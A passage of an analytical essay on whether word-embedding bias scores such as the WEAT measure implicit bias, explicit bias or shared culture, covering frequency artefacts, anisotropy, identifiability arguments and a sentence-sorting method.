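Two words can have similar vectors because they occur near each other (direct, or first-order, co-occurrence) or because they occur near the same other words (shared-context, or second-order, co-occurrence). Cosine similarity mainly reflects shared contexts. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) illustrate the difference in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* with the words "nurse" and "she". Both occur near "woman" and "girl", which is relevant to gender, but they also both occur near "midwife" and "nursing", which raises the cosine for reasons more related to the job. Similarly, "billionaire" and "banker" were among the words that contributed most to making "CEO" appear male.

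"Marovians" could therefore become similar to "poverty" without anyone using the two words together, if both often occurred near "slum" and "charity". Brunet and colleagues found such cases in the *New York Times*, where some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms.

The distinction between explicit and implicit bias is about what people would report if asked, so it doesn't correspond to the distinction between direct co-occurrence and shared contexts, which is about the text. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, come close to equating shared contexts with implicit bias when they argue that embeddings can detect associations that writers allude to but never state. Embeddings may well do this, but a shared context can also come from housing statistics, or from open hostility,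 if some people call Marovians "vermin" and others write about vermin and filth.

Rekabsaz and colleagues propose measuring bias from direct co-occurrence alone. They compared scores from this method and the cosine method with the share of women in 40 American occupations. With vectors from word2vec, another widely used embedding program, the rank correlation was 0.55 for the cosine method and 0.66 for the direct one. With GloVe, the direct method's correlation was slightly lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.60. The direct method lets a researcher see which words produced the result, but it misses synonyms. Comparing scores with job statistics tests how well they reflect the workforce, not how well they reflect anyone's attitude.

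### Whose bias it could be

Caliskan and colleagues suggest that researchers could compare groups by applying the test to text that each group wrote, or study people who are no longer alive. This requires knowing who wrote the text. Even then, the score gives more weight to people with more text in the corpus, whereas a mean IAT score weights each person equally. Someone who posts 50 times a day contributes far more than someone who posts once a month, and a web page copied by 1,000 sites may count 1,000 times.

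The score could instead describe what readers encounter, since newspapers write for their readers and readers learn from newspapers. But the program gives articles of the same length equal weight, no matter how many people read them.

Durrheim and colleagues favour a third interpretation, in which an embedding measures the "bias environment" of a language community, meaning the shared associations that surround its members as they think and act. This interpretation fits the method best, because the program pools everyone's words. They are also more optimistic than most critics about how well the method works. In one study they review, people rated how strongly words like "boxing" and "nanny" suggested a gender, a race or a class. Their ratings correlated with the words' positions in an embedding at 0.88 for gender, 0.70 for race and 0.52 for class.

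These are strong results, but the raters judged what the words suggest, and a person can know that "nanny" suggests a woman without wanting it to. The agreement supports using embeddings to measure associations that people in a culture recognise. It is weaker evidence about people's own attitudes, explicit or implicit, particularly as Nosek and Hansen found almost no relationship between people's beliefs about their society's preferences and their own IAT scores.

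### How often a word occurs

*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) describes the WEAT score as a joint effect of explicit and implicit bias, but the score also depends on things that are neither, most clearly word frequency. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia and trained embeddings on the result. Shuffling kept each word's frequency the same but made its neighbours random, so the text no longer contained any associations with men or women.

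The scores still showed gender bias. Common words scored as male, with large effect sizes for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words scored as female. This is probably because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A simpler measure based on direct co-occurrence showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly towards male for all words.

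Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deliberately changed word frequencies. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred only 10,000 times, and left "she" almost as common as before. In the GloVe embeddings, "war" and "battle" then scored as more female than "hostess". Scores for ethnicity and wealth shifted similarly when they changed the frequency of "european" or "poor".

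In a WEAT, much of this distortion should cancel out if the two target sets contain equally common words, because it affects both sets alike. But White and Black names are rarely equally common in American text, and van Loon and colleagues showed how misleading the result can be. They used 1.12 billion tweets from 2010 to 2014 to compute a separate anti-Black WEAT score for each of 214 metropolitan areas, with the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 study. Most areas had too few tweets to train good embeddings from scratch, so the researchers first trained a model on a million tweets drawn equally from all areas, then trained it further on 500,000 tweets from one area at a time. They did this five times for each area and averaged the scores.

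They compared the scores with five measures of racial animus in the same places. Two came from visitors to Project Implicit: the average race IAT score, and the average difference in how warmly people said they felt towards White and Black Americans. Two came from white respondents to a national election survey, who answered questions about racial resentment and affirmative action. The last was residential segregation. The table gives standardised coefficients, which equal ordinary correlations when there are no controls:

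| Measure | No controls | Social and demographic controls | Control for how often Black names occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT score | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Stated warmth difference | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five relationships were statistically significant, both without controls and after the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population, rural households and part of the country. In the last three rows, areas with more anti-Black WEAT scores had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. These results give reason to doubt that Twitter reveals a region's prejudice, as a researcher who had looked only at the first two rows might have concluded.

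When van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of names on Twitter that were distinctively Black, none of the five relationships was significant. They attribute this to word frequency. People use negative words less often than positive ones, and embeddings place rare words near each other, so a rare name ends up closer to the negative words whatever people write about its bearers. Black names are rarest on Twitter where few Black Americans live, so these areas got the most anti-Black scores. The share of Black residents is also related to many of the measures of animus, which creates a correlation between those measures and the WEAT.

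Some small relationships may be real. The coefficient for segregation is the same in the last two columns, and a true effect of about 0.1 would be hard to detect with 214 areas. But most of the apparent success came from counting names. The study also could not have shown whether the tweets reflected implicit or explicit bias, because average IAT scores and average stated warmth correlated at 0.89 across the areas.

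Rare words cause a further problem because a few documents can greatly change their vectors. Brunet and colleagues reversed the *New York Times* score by removing 0.07 percent of the articles, chosen for their influence. Removing articles at random made almost no difference. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists.

### Unevenly spread vectors

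Cosine similarity works best when vectors point in all directions about equally. In many embeddings, the vectors cluster in one region, a property called anisotropy. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98, so they look almost identical. But if every vector in the embedding has a first number of about 10, that number doesn't distinguish any word from another. Without it, the two vectors point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1.

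Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured the problem in seven models. The average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.06 in word2vec and 0.19 in GloVe. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, it was 0.997. They corrected the vectors with a method called ZCA whitening:

$$\mathbf{z} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

ZCA whitening subtracts the average vector, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, from each vector $\mathbf{x}$. It then uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the vectors vary, to shrink the directions in which they vary a lot and stretch those in which they vary little. Of the methods that even out variation this way, ZCA changes the original vectors least.

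Ono and colleagues ran the ten tests from 2017 on each model before and after the correction, making 70 comparisons. A significant association disappeared in 12 of them, and a new one emerged in 10. Before the correction, weapons scored as more pleasant than musical instruments in GPT-2, with an effect size of −0.87. Afterward, the effect size was 1.05, in the expected direction. Race scores mostly fell, and 8 of the 12 associations that disappeared were in race tests. In GloVe, the effect size for the longest lists of White and Black names dropped from 0.95 to 0.24, although two tests with shorter lists stayed significant. The association of men with careers and women with family hardly changed, from 1.72 to 1.63.

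The GloVe embeddings in this study were smaller than those Caliskan and colleagues used, so the drop to 0.24 doesn't directly overturn their 1.41. The correction also doesn't help every model match people's ratings of how related two words are. On a standard set of 353 word pairs, the correlation between cosines and ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.62 for GPT-2 and from 0.48 to 0.59 for GloVe, but fell from 0.69 to 0.66 for word2vec, whose vectors were already fairly evenly spread.

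Ono and colleagues do not establish why the race scores fell most, but word frequency is a plausible reason. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues found that word frequency is closely related to the two directions in which word2vec vectors vary most, and whitening shrinks such directions. If the gap between White and Black names partly reflected their frequency, the correction would reduce it. Ono and colleagues did not compare the corrected scores with people's response times, so it is still unknown whether the correction brings the WEAT closer to measuring implicit bias.

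## The argument that embedding scores mix explicit and implicit bias

*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) calls the WEAT score "a joint effect of explicit and implicit bias" and says that it gives a correct understanding of neither. Anthony Greenwald, who introduced the IAT with two colleagues in 1998, wrote the paper with Bo Wang and Baixiang Xue of Tianjin University. He had earlier called the WEAT a useful proxy and said that its results match the IAT more closely than they match self-reports, in *An AI stereotype catcher*, a commentary that *Science* published alongside the WEAT in April 2017.

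Greenwald signed both statements, and they are compatible if implicit bias has the larger weight in the text score. Suppose that explicit and implicit bias vary independently and equally across many topics, and that the score gives implicit bias a weight of 0.8 and explicit bias a weight of 0.2. The score would correlate at 0.97 with implicit bias and at 0.24 with explicit bias, so it would be a joint effect of the two and also a very good proxy for implicit bias. With equal weights, both correlations would be 0.71, and the score would be no better a proxy for one than for the other. The 2019 paper doesn't estimate any weights.

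A proxy can rank topics well enough from least to most biased and still mislead on the few where explicit and implicit bias diverge, which are often the ones people care about. Caliskan and colleagues hoped for more than a ranking. They raised the possibility that the statistics of language reflect all implicit human biases, and suggested that researchers who suspect an implicit association could try the WEAT on a suitable text before testing people. Their results table compares the WEAT only with the IAT, so it can't show whether the WEAT would have matched self-reports just as well.

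### The premises

Wang, Xue and Greenwald make the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Text carries what people choose to say about a group.
2. Text also carries associations that people don't intend to state.
3. The two can differ.
4. An embedding score adds up all of the text.
5. Therefore the score identifies neither explicit nor implicit bias.

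Opinions stated in writing differ from self-reports. The 2019 paper defines explicit bias as bias that someone deliberately expresses, which is broader than what a person reports when asked. A survey asks everybody the same question, whereas writers choose their subjects, and hardly anyone writes that they like two groups equally. In the Project Implicit data, 60 percent of Americans reported no racial preference, 29 percent preferred White people, and the remaining 11 percent had a different preference. If only people with a preference wrote about it, and all wrote equally often, 29 out of every 40 statements would favour White people. The openly stated bias in a text could therefore be much stronger than the average survey answer, even if every writer were sincere.

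The premise about unintended associations is more contentious. Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, describe two ways a child could pick up a stereotype from language. One is a direct statement, such as "Men make better scientists than women". The other is the pattern of words that occur near "scientist" in everything the child hears or reads. They think people's biases almost certainly shape such patterns.

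One could object that every published sentence involves deliberate choice, since somebody picked the words and an editor may have revised them. But a writer can choose each word deliberately without noticing the pattern across many sentences. A sports reporter may call one player "powerful" and another "clever", with a good reason each time, and be surprised to learn that over ten years nearly all his powerful players were Black and nearly all his clever ones White. This pattern would be implicit in the sense that he was unaware of it, but it wouldn't be automatic, since he had time to reconsider every word and could start balancing his adjectives once he knew. The objection therefore refutes the claim that text captures quick, uncontrolled responses, but text could still reflect associations that writers haven't noticed.

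A more serious difficulty is that an unintended pattern need not come from anyone's attitude, as with the crime report and the census fact about the invented Marovians. It may instead reflect which topics people talk about. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that people speak of heads more often than kidneys, though kidneys are not rarer.

Prejudice can influence what people choose to write about, so the effects of topics and minds on embeddings are not fully separate. There is also evidence that embeddings reflect stereotypes as well as facts. Caliskan and Lewis review a 2018 study by Garg and colleagues, which examined the gender associations of occupations in an embedding. The share of women in each occupation explained 45 percent of the variation in these associations, while online workers' ratings of each occupation's gender stereotype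 explained 66 percent. But the workers were answering a direct question, so the result supports the view that embeddings reflect people's minds, not that they reflect implicit bias in particular.

Whether explicit and implicit bias differ depends on the topic. IAT scores and self-reports diverge on race but hardly at all on politics. Wang, Xue and Greenwald allow for this by saying that embedding scores mix the two only if the explicit and implicit biases in language differ. A gap between people's IAT scores and self-reports also doesn't guarantee a gap between the explicit and implicit bias in a text, because some associations that slow people down on the IAT may never affect what they write.

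Under the 2019 paper's definitions, the same bias can be both explicit and implicit. The paper defines implicit bias as an inner bias that a person either isn't aware of or doesn't truthfully report. For example, a man might say in a survey that he has no racial preference, then post slurs under a false name that evening. His bias is explicit because he expresses it deliberately in the posts, but it is also implicit because he didn't report it truthfully. Anonymous writing contains plenty of such cases, and for them there is no clear way to say how much of the score is implicit.

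The premise that the score adds up all of the text is true of the co-occurrence counts, which pool every sentence, but sentences needn't affect the score equally. A WEAT that uses first names compares the vectors for those names, and sweeping opinions about Black Americans rarely include a name such as Latisha. Such opinions can still affect the score through shared contexts, but perhaps only weakly. The argument holds only if both kinds of bias contribute something, and it is no reason to think they contribute similar amounts.

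### Two texts with the same score

A simple equation makes the conclusion exact:

$$\text{score} = aE + bI + cN$$

Here E is the explicit bias in the text, I is the implicit bias, and N is everything else that affects the score, such as word frequency, accurate reporting and the uneven spread of the vectors. The weights a, b and c determine how much each contributes. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and N is zero.

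One corpus comes from a forum where people say what they think, with explicit bias E = 0.8 and implicit bias I = 0.4. Its score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Another comes from a polite magazine, with E = 0.2 and I = 1.0. Its score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6. The scores are identical even though implicit bias is two and a half times as strong in the magazine. With these weights, any corpus in which E and I add up to 1.2 gets the same score.

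Changes over time are equally ambiguous. If the magazine's score fell from 0.6 to 0.5 over a decade, its writers might have stopped stating what little prejudice they once did, with their implicit bias unchanged. Or their implicit bias might have fallen from 1.0 to 0.8. The two kinds of bias can also cancel out. If writers praise a group that they unwittingly associate with unpleasant things, their text could have E = −0.6 and I = 0.6, so it would score zero and look unbiased.

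Measuring explicit bias with a survey and subtracting it from the score helps only if the researcher also knows the weights, and if what writers report on the survey is the same as the explicit bias in their text. Suppose a survey of the magazine's writers gives the correct value of 0.2 for E. The implicit bias is then (0.6 − 0.2a)/b, which is 1.0 if both weights are 0.5, 0.7 if a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, and 2.2 if a is 0.8 and b is 0.2.

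Setting N to zero also favored the measure. In the Twitter study by van Loon and colleagues, the embedding scores' links with average IAT scores and average stated warmth remained statistically significant after controlling for the share of Black residents in each area, with coefficients of 0.12 and 0.16. They lost significance only when the researchers controlled for how often Black names occurred. The differences in score between areas in that corpus may therefore have come almost entirely from cN. A text with neither explicit nor implicit bias could likewise score 0.6 from cN alone.

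The equation is a simplification. The WEAT divides by a standard deviation, so its parts don't strictly add up, and the weights may vary by topic or corpus. Neither complication makes it easier to recover I from the score.

### Whether more text could separate them

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that text alone can't show which parts of an embedding reflect explicit bias and which reflect implicit bias. Their argument applies to a single bias score and also to the hundreds of numbers an embedding contains for each word, where the two biases may leave different traces. They treat each document as the product of hidden factors. One is the construct a researcher wants to measure, and the others are nuisances like topic, style and length. If implicit bias is the construct, explicit bias is one of the nuisances.

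The proposition's first main assumption is that the hidden factors are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of zero and the same spread. The second is that the program learns without labels, by finding the model that makes the observed documents most probable. Under these assumptions, the program can recover the factors only up to a rotation.

The case of two factors shows why. Define two new quantities:

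$$U = \frac{E + I}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad V = \frac{I - E}{\sqrt{2}}$$

U is the overall level of bias, and V is the gap between implicit and explicit bias. If E and I are independent and normal with equal spread, so are U and V, because the documents form a round cloud in a plot of E against I, and rotating it by 45 degrees doesn't change its shape. U and V also determine E and I, since E = (U − V)/√2 and I = (U + V)/√2.

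For any process that produces text from E and I, a second process could start from U and V, convert them into E and I, and then proceed in the same way. Both would produce the same documents with the same probabilities, so no amount of text could show whether the basic factors are explicit and implicit bias or a level and a gap. Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

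The argument does not rely heavily on the assumption of normal distributions. The 2026 proof draws on a more general theorem, which Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. That theorem requires only that the factors be independent, with a joint density that is the product of their separate densities. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations then preserve the overall distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one. Some of these are more complicated than a rotation, so the theorem also covers distributions that look different when rotated.

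Independence is a more doubtful assumption, since people who report more racial bias also tend to have higher IAT scores. But correlation doesn't make normally distributed factors separable. They form an oval cloud, which one can squeeze into a circle, turn, and stretch back into the same oval. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for dependent factors in general, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

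They also warned against reading the theorem as proof that separation is impossible in practice, because real data may have structure that a program can exploit if its designers make the right assumptions. But their own experiments were discouraging. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images for which they knew the true factors, such as an object's shape and position. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers could not reliably identify the good models without using the true factors.

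### Whether the proposition applies to the WEAT

Taken literally, it doesn't. GloVe fits vectors to a table of counts and doesn't model documents as the product of normally distributed factors. The WEAT is also immune to rotation of the word vectors. If R is a matrix that rotates every vector in an embedding, then

$$(R\mathbf{u}) \cdot (R\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

A rotation also preserves lengths, so every cosine stays the same, as does the WEAT score. Rotation is a problem for a researcher who labels one of an embedding's 300 numbers "implicit bias", because that number would change, but the WEAT doesn't rely on any single coordinate.

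The WEAT is only partly unsupervised. The program learns the vectors without labels, but people choose the word lists. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the impossibility theorem is a reason to bring in outside information, either as supervision or as assumptions built into the method. Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words are outside information, and they direct the score towards pleasantness rather than the thousands of other things the vectors encode.

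But the word lists contain no information about intention. "Filth" is on the unpleasant list whether a writer uses it in a deliberate slur or unwittingly writes about Marovians and dirty streets in the same paragraphs. The lists help separate pleasant from unpleasant associations, but not stated from unstated ones. To do that, a researcher needs information about that distinction, such as text from people whose survey answers and IAT scores are on record. Wang, Xue and Greenwald try to get this information from the text itself by sorting sentences by the words they contain.

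Li and colleagues make another argument that comes closer to the WEAT. Suppose a perfect program did separate the construct from the nuisances, so that each vector had one part, **c**, for the construct and another, **z**, for everything else. The cosine would mix them again:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{c}_u \cdot \mathbf{c}_v + \mathbf{z}_u \cdot \mathbf{z}_v}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert \, \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

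The original argument concerned pairs of documents, but the cosine formula is the same for pairs of words. Suppose the first number in each vector comes from unintended associations and the second from open statements, and that "Marovians" is (−1, 3) and "filth" is (1, 3). The two words point in opposite directions on the first number alone, but the cosine of the full vectors is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8 because the open statements dominate. The WEAT's subtractions remove some of this influence, since anything that brings a group equally close to the pleasant and unpleasant words cancels out. However, open hostility towards one group still affects the score because it brings that group closer to the unpleasant words only.

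Li and colleagues cite the 2017 WEAT paper as an example of the "proxy presumption", in which researchers rename a convenient geometric property as a social construct without enough validation. This criticism is a little harsh on Caliskan and colleagues, who matched their results to published IATs and warned against comparing the effect sizes directly. It is fairer to later readers who took the match as proof that the WEAT measures implicit bias. Li and colleagues point out that a confounding variable can produce a high correlation by itself and propose a validation protocol to check for this.

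### Blend, culture or lean

Even if the WEAT score doesn't identify implicit bias, it could still reflect one of several things. Wang, Xue and Greenwald conclude that it reflects both kinds of bias, which means that a and b in the equation are both well above zero. Early in the paper they say the score "is actually" a joint effect, but later they say it "can actually be" one. The weaker claim is well supported, because the calculation doesn't separate explicit from implicit bias. The stronger claim would require evidence that each kind of bias affects the score when the other is held constant, and their argument from premises doesn't provide any.

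The score may instead measure something that is related to both explicit and implicit bias but isn't a mixture of them. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) take this view in *The Geometry of Culture*, arguing that embeddings detect widely shared cultural associations, including ones that people consciously report, and that bias appears in embeddings because the culture is biased. Their survey of 398 Americans supplied the ratings of words like "boxing" and "nanny" that Durrheim and colleagues reviewed. Across four embeddings, the correlations with those ratings ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, from 0.40 to 0.60 for class, and from 0.17 (Google's scanned books) to 0.70 (Google News) for race.

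One of their examples is techno, which music historians trace partly to African American artists in Detroit in the 1980s. Both the survey and the Google News embedding placed it towards the White end of the scale. The embedding reproduced a common impression, not a fact about the music's origins or a preference for or against anyone. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (2020) found a similar pattern in beliefs about people. Embeddings ranked about 75 percent of the surveyed beliefs correctly, even with the best measure chosen for each type of belief. They were almost perfect on the most extreme beliefs, which respondents tend to agree about, and much less consistent on the rest. We would expect this of a measure of common knowledge. Respondents also reported all of these beliefs when asked, which counts against a purely implicit reading.

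The remaining view is that the score mostly reflects one kind of bias. Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024), in *Echoes of Culture*, compared embeddings with Americans' attitudes on 55 topics and found strong relationships with implicitly measured attitudes but not with explicitly measured ones. That would give implicit bias much more weight in the score than explicit bias (b well above a). Bhatia and Walasek (2023) even claim that the models themselves possess human-like implicit attitudes. Charlesworth and Cunningham describe what the text contains as cultural representations, so their result also fits the view that embeddings measure culture, if culture shapes quick responses more than considered answers. The surveys that matched embeddings well mostly asked what a word suggests or what people are like, whereas explicit attitude measures ask what the respondent prefers. A measure of culture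 could easily match answers to the first kind of question without matching personal preferences.

The cultural reading explains the most on present evidence, since it accounts for why embedding scores agree with both implicit and explicit measures. A better test would use text by writers whose attitudes differ from those of the surrounding culture. Caliskan and Lewis note that White Americans tend to associate White people with good things on the IAT, while Black Americans show no such bias or the opposite one. Suppose a researcher collected text written only by Black Americans who had little IAT bias but reported a clear preference for Black people. A WEAT score as pro-White as that of American text in general would suggest that the test measures culture. A score near zero would suggest implicit bias, a clearly pro-Black score would suggest explicit bias, and a score between zero and clearly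 pro-Black would suggest a blend of the two. The researcher would first have to match the names for frequency, because Black names would probably be more common in such text, which could make the score less anti-Black whatever the writers felt.

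## Sorting sentences to measure the two biases separately

Wang, Xue and Greenwald proposed scoring explicit and implicit bias separately from the same text. They pick out sentences that resemble survey answers and sentences that resemble IAT items, then measure how positive each group is.

Survey questions, which measure explicit bias, name the group, while an IAT, which measures implicit bias, shows people members of the group. So a sentence counts as explicit if it pairs an attribute word with a category word, and as implicit if it pairs an attribute word with an exemplar word.

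### From sentences to scores

The paper's example "Flower is not beautiful" counts towards explicit bias because it pairs the category word "flower" with the attribute word "beautiful". "Rose is beautiful" uses the exemplar word "rose" instead of the category word, so it counts towards implicit bias, but the bias is still about flowers in general.

A sentiment classifier, a program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, then gives each sentence a score of +1, 0 or −1. It has to consider the whole sentence because the attribute word alone can mislead. "Flower is not beautiful" contains a pleasant word but scores −1, while "Rose is beautiful" scores +1. The bias is a difference between two averages:

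$$\text{bias} = \text{mean}_{s \in S_1}\, p(s) - \text{mean}_{s \in S_2}\, p(s)$$

Here p(s) is the score of sentence s, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sentences about the two things being compared, such as flowers and insects. The explicit score uses only sentences with category words, and the implicit score uses only sentences with exemplar words.

Suppose a small corpus has four category-word sentences about flowers. "Flower is not beautiful" scores −1 and the others score +1, +1 and 0, so the mean is 0.25. Four category-word sentences about insects score −1, −1, +1 and 0, so their mean is −0.25. The explicit bias is 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5 in favour of flowers. The corpus also has four exemplar-word sentences about flowers, such as "Rose is beautiful", which score +1, +1, +1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. Four about wasps and moths score −1, −1, 0 and 0, with a mean of −0.5. The implicit bias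 is 0.75 − (−0.5) = 1.25, so this corpus would appear to favour flowers more strongly at the implicit level.

The method handles negation much better than word embeddings do. Of the five sentences about the invented Marovians, a good classifier would no longer score the denial, "Marovians are not filth", as negative. But the slur, the quotation, the crime report and the census fact would probably all score −1, and all would count as explicit bias because each contains the word "Marovians". The classifier scores the sentence rather than the writer's opinion of the group, so a report of a murder is negative whether Marovians were the killers or the victims.

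### Four corpora and four comparisons

Wang, Xue and Greenwald applied the method to 99 million sentences from the English Wikipedia, 7 million from the Chinese Wikipedia, 100 million from Twitter and 77 million from Weibo, a Chinese social network. They compared insects with flowers, weapons with musical instruments, African Americans with European Americans, and China with America. The first three pairs came from earlier IAT and WEAT studies, and they added the last to compare cultures. They translated the English word lists for the Chinese corpora.

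In both English corpora, the explicit and implicit scores for race had opposite signs. Sentences with category words favoured African Americans, while sentences with first names favoured European Americans. In the Chinese corpora, the two scores had opposite signs for nationality (China versus America) but not for race. The gap between explicit and implicit scores was mostly larger for race and nationality than for flowers and weapons. For race and nationality, it was also larger on Wikipedia than on social media.

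The paper presents these results as consistent with research on the IAT. The implicit race score is, but the explicit one doesn't match self-reports, which the paper's introduction describes as showing almost no racial preference. The explicit score may favour African Americans because of when writers name the group. An encyclopedia often describes somebody as the first African American to receive an honour, but hardly ever as the first European American.

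To check how far the conclusions depended on their choices, the researchers reran the English analyses 10,000 times for each of three choices, using random subsets of the exemplar words. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the conclusions stayed the same:

| What they varied | Twitter | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Which exemplar words | 97.81 | 100.0 |
| How many exemplar words | 91.05 | 99.60 |
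| Sentiment classifier | 96.68 | 90.45 |

These figures are reassuring about the word lists and the software, but they don't test the sorting rule, because every run used it. The results would be equally robust if the rule labelled the two kinds of sentence the wrong way round.

The researchers also calculated both scores month by month on Twitter and Weibo. The implicit scores varied less over time, except for China and America. The researchers suggest that implicit bias is steadier than the opinions people express in different company, and might therefore be a better guide to behaviour.

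Part of the difference may come from the number of sentences. For race on Twitter, there were about three times as many exemplar-word sentences (113,057) as category-word sentences (36,341). Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this alone could make the explicit score fluctuate about 1.8 times as much from month to month. China and America, the exception, is also the only pair with clearly more category-word sentences on both platforms. However, the two counts for insects and flowers on Weibo were almost equal, and the implicit score was still steadier. Another possible reason is that one news story can change what people write about "African Americans" for a month but is unlikely to affect sentences about dozens of different first names.

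*Automatically Distinguishing People's Explicit and Implicit Attitude Bias by Bridging Psychological Measurements* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a longer journal version of the 2019 paper. Only Wang and Xue are credited on both versions, and Greenwald is not credited on the second. The 2024 version keeps the sorting rule and the main findings, and adds robustness checks on the Chinese corpora, where the conclusions held in 91 to 98 percent of runs. It also compares the method with the WEAT and with SEAT, a version of the WEAT for whole sentences, and discusses how the work could help remove bias from generative AI. Two of its sentence counts are about a tenth of the 2019 figures but begin with the same digits, so one version probably contains a typing error.

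The 2024 version also argues that text has an advantage over surveys and IATs because people who wrote a text years ago, unlike people taking a test, did not know that anyone would measure them. This is an advantage, but writers know they have readers, and the paper explains its own results by saying that people adjust what they write to suit those readers.

### Groups and their members

The main weakness of the sorting rule is that "Rose is beautiful" is as deliberate as "Flowers are beautiful". Anyone who writes either sentence is openly stating an opinion and would presumably give the same opinion if asked. A survey could ask people how much they like roses, and their answers would still be self-reports.

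The IAT is an implicit measure because it times people's responses, not because it uses exemplars. It also uses category labels, since people sort each face under the heading "Black" or "White". The rule for sorting sentences has no equivalent to the timing.

The rule does separate talk about groups from talk about their members. Beukeboom (2025), in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, treats this as a difference in how far a speaker generalises. Statements about a whole category, such as "Girls are sweet", are at one end, and statements about one person on one occasion are at the other. People often make both kinds of statement together. In one of his examples, a speaker mentions that Lucy helped her mother yesterday and adds that girls are really helpful. If "helped" and "helpful" were attribute words and "Lucy" an exemplar word, the sorting rule would count the first remark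 as implicit bias and the second as explicit bias, although the speaker offers the first as evidence for the second.

The difference between how people describe a group and how they describe its members is worth measuring, because people can praise a group in general and speak badly of the members they meet, or the reverse. But if the sorting measures that difference, the opposite signs for race would mean only that sentences about African Americans as a group were relatively positive and sentences containing typically Black names were relatively negative. They would not show that the same writers held one attitude openly and another unknowingly, and the two kinds of sentence may even come from different writers.

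The exemplars are also different kinds of thing in different topics. A rose is a type of flower, so "Rose is beautiful" is a generalisation, and sentences about roses cover much the same subjects as sentences about flowers. A first name usually refers to one person, so sentences containing "Latisha" may be about a singer, a character in a novel or the victim of a crime, while sentences containing "African Americans" may be about voting or the history of slavery. One would therefore expect a larger gap for race than for flowers even if nobody was hiding anything.

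### Social desirability as an explanation

Wang, Xue and Greenwald attribute the gaps to social desirability. People have more reason to conceal their views about race than about flowers, which would explain the larger gaps on social topics. Wikipedia requires its writers to conform to mainstream values more than Twitter does, which would explain the larger gaps on Wikipedia. Different topics are also sensitive in different countries, so race would matter more in English text and China's relationship with America more in Chinese text.

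The explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the pattern it is supposed to explain. The researchers didn't measure how much pressure the writers felt or whether anyone concealed an opinion. The same idea could also have explained the opposite result. The paper's introduction cites research showing that social media users adapt their posts to an imagined audience, so their posts may not reflect what they think. If the gap had been larger on Twitter, that adaptation would have been a natural explanation. A better test would be to predict a result in advance and then check it, for example by comparing what the same people post under their own names and anonymously.

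Each pattern has other possible causes. On Wikipedia, a sentence about an ethnic group tends to come from an article on history or population, while a sentence with a first name tends to come from a biography. On Twitter, both kinds of sentence may come from ordinary conversation, which would bring the scores closer together. In Chinese text, readers and writers may not recognise a translated American first name as typically Black, so the implicit race score might have little to do with race.

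Comparing the scores with data from people would help choose between these explanations, but the researchers had no survey answers or IAT scores from the writers and compared only the general pattern with published findings. For flowers and insects, almost any measure of pleasantness would pass that check. By contrast, Bhatia and Walasek compared predictions from their embedding-based method with human data on implicit attitudes.

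### Running the WEAT without explicit sentences

Wang, Xue and Greenwald also used the sorting rule to modify the WEAT. They first ran the standard test on each full corpus, which they say measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias. They then deleted the explicit sentences, ran the test again on what remained, and interpreted the new score as implicit bias. In most cases the two scores differed significantly. As with the sentiment scores, the differences were larger for social topics and on Wikipedia.

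The researchers describe the remaining text in two ways. When they explain the modified WEAT, they say they deleted only the sentences that pair a category word with an attribute word. But when they describe the experiments in general, they say they ran the WEAT on text without either kind of sentence. For race on the English Wikipedia, the two descriptions differ by nearly 1.9 million sentences. If the researchers deleted both kinds, then by their own reasoning they removed the evidence of implicit bias along with the evidence of explicit bias, and it is hard to see why running the WEAT on the remaining text should measure either.

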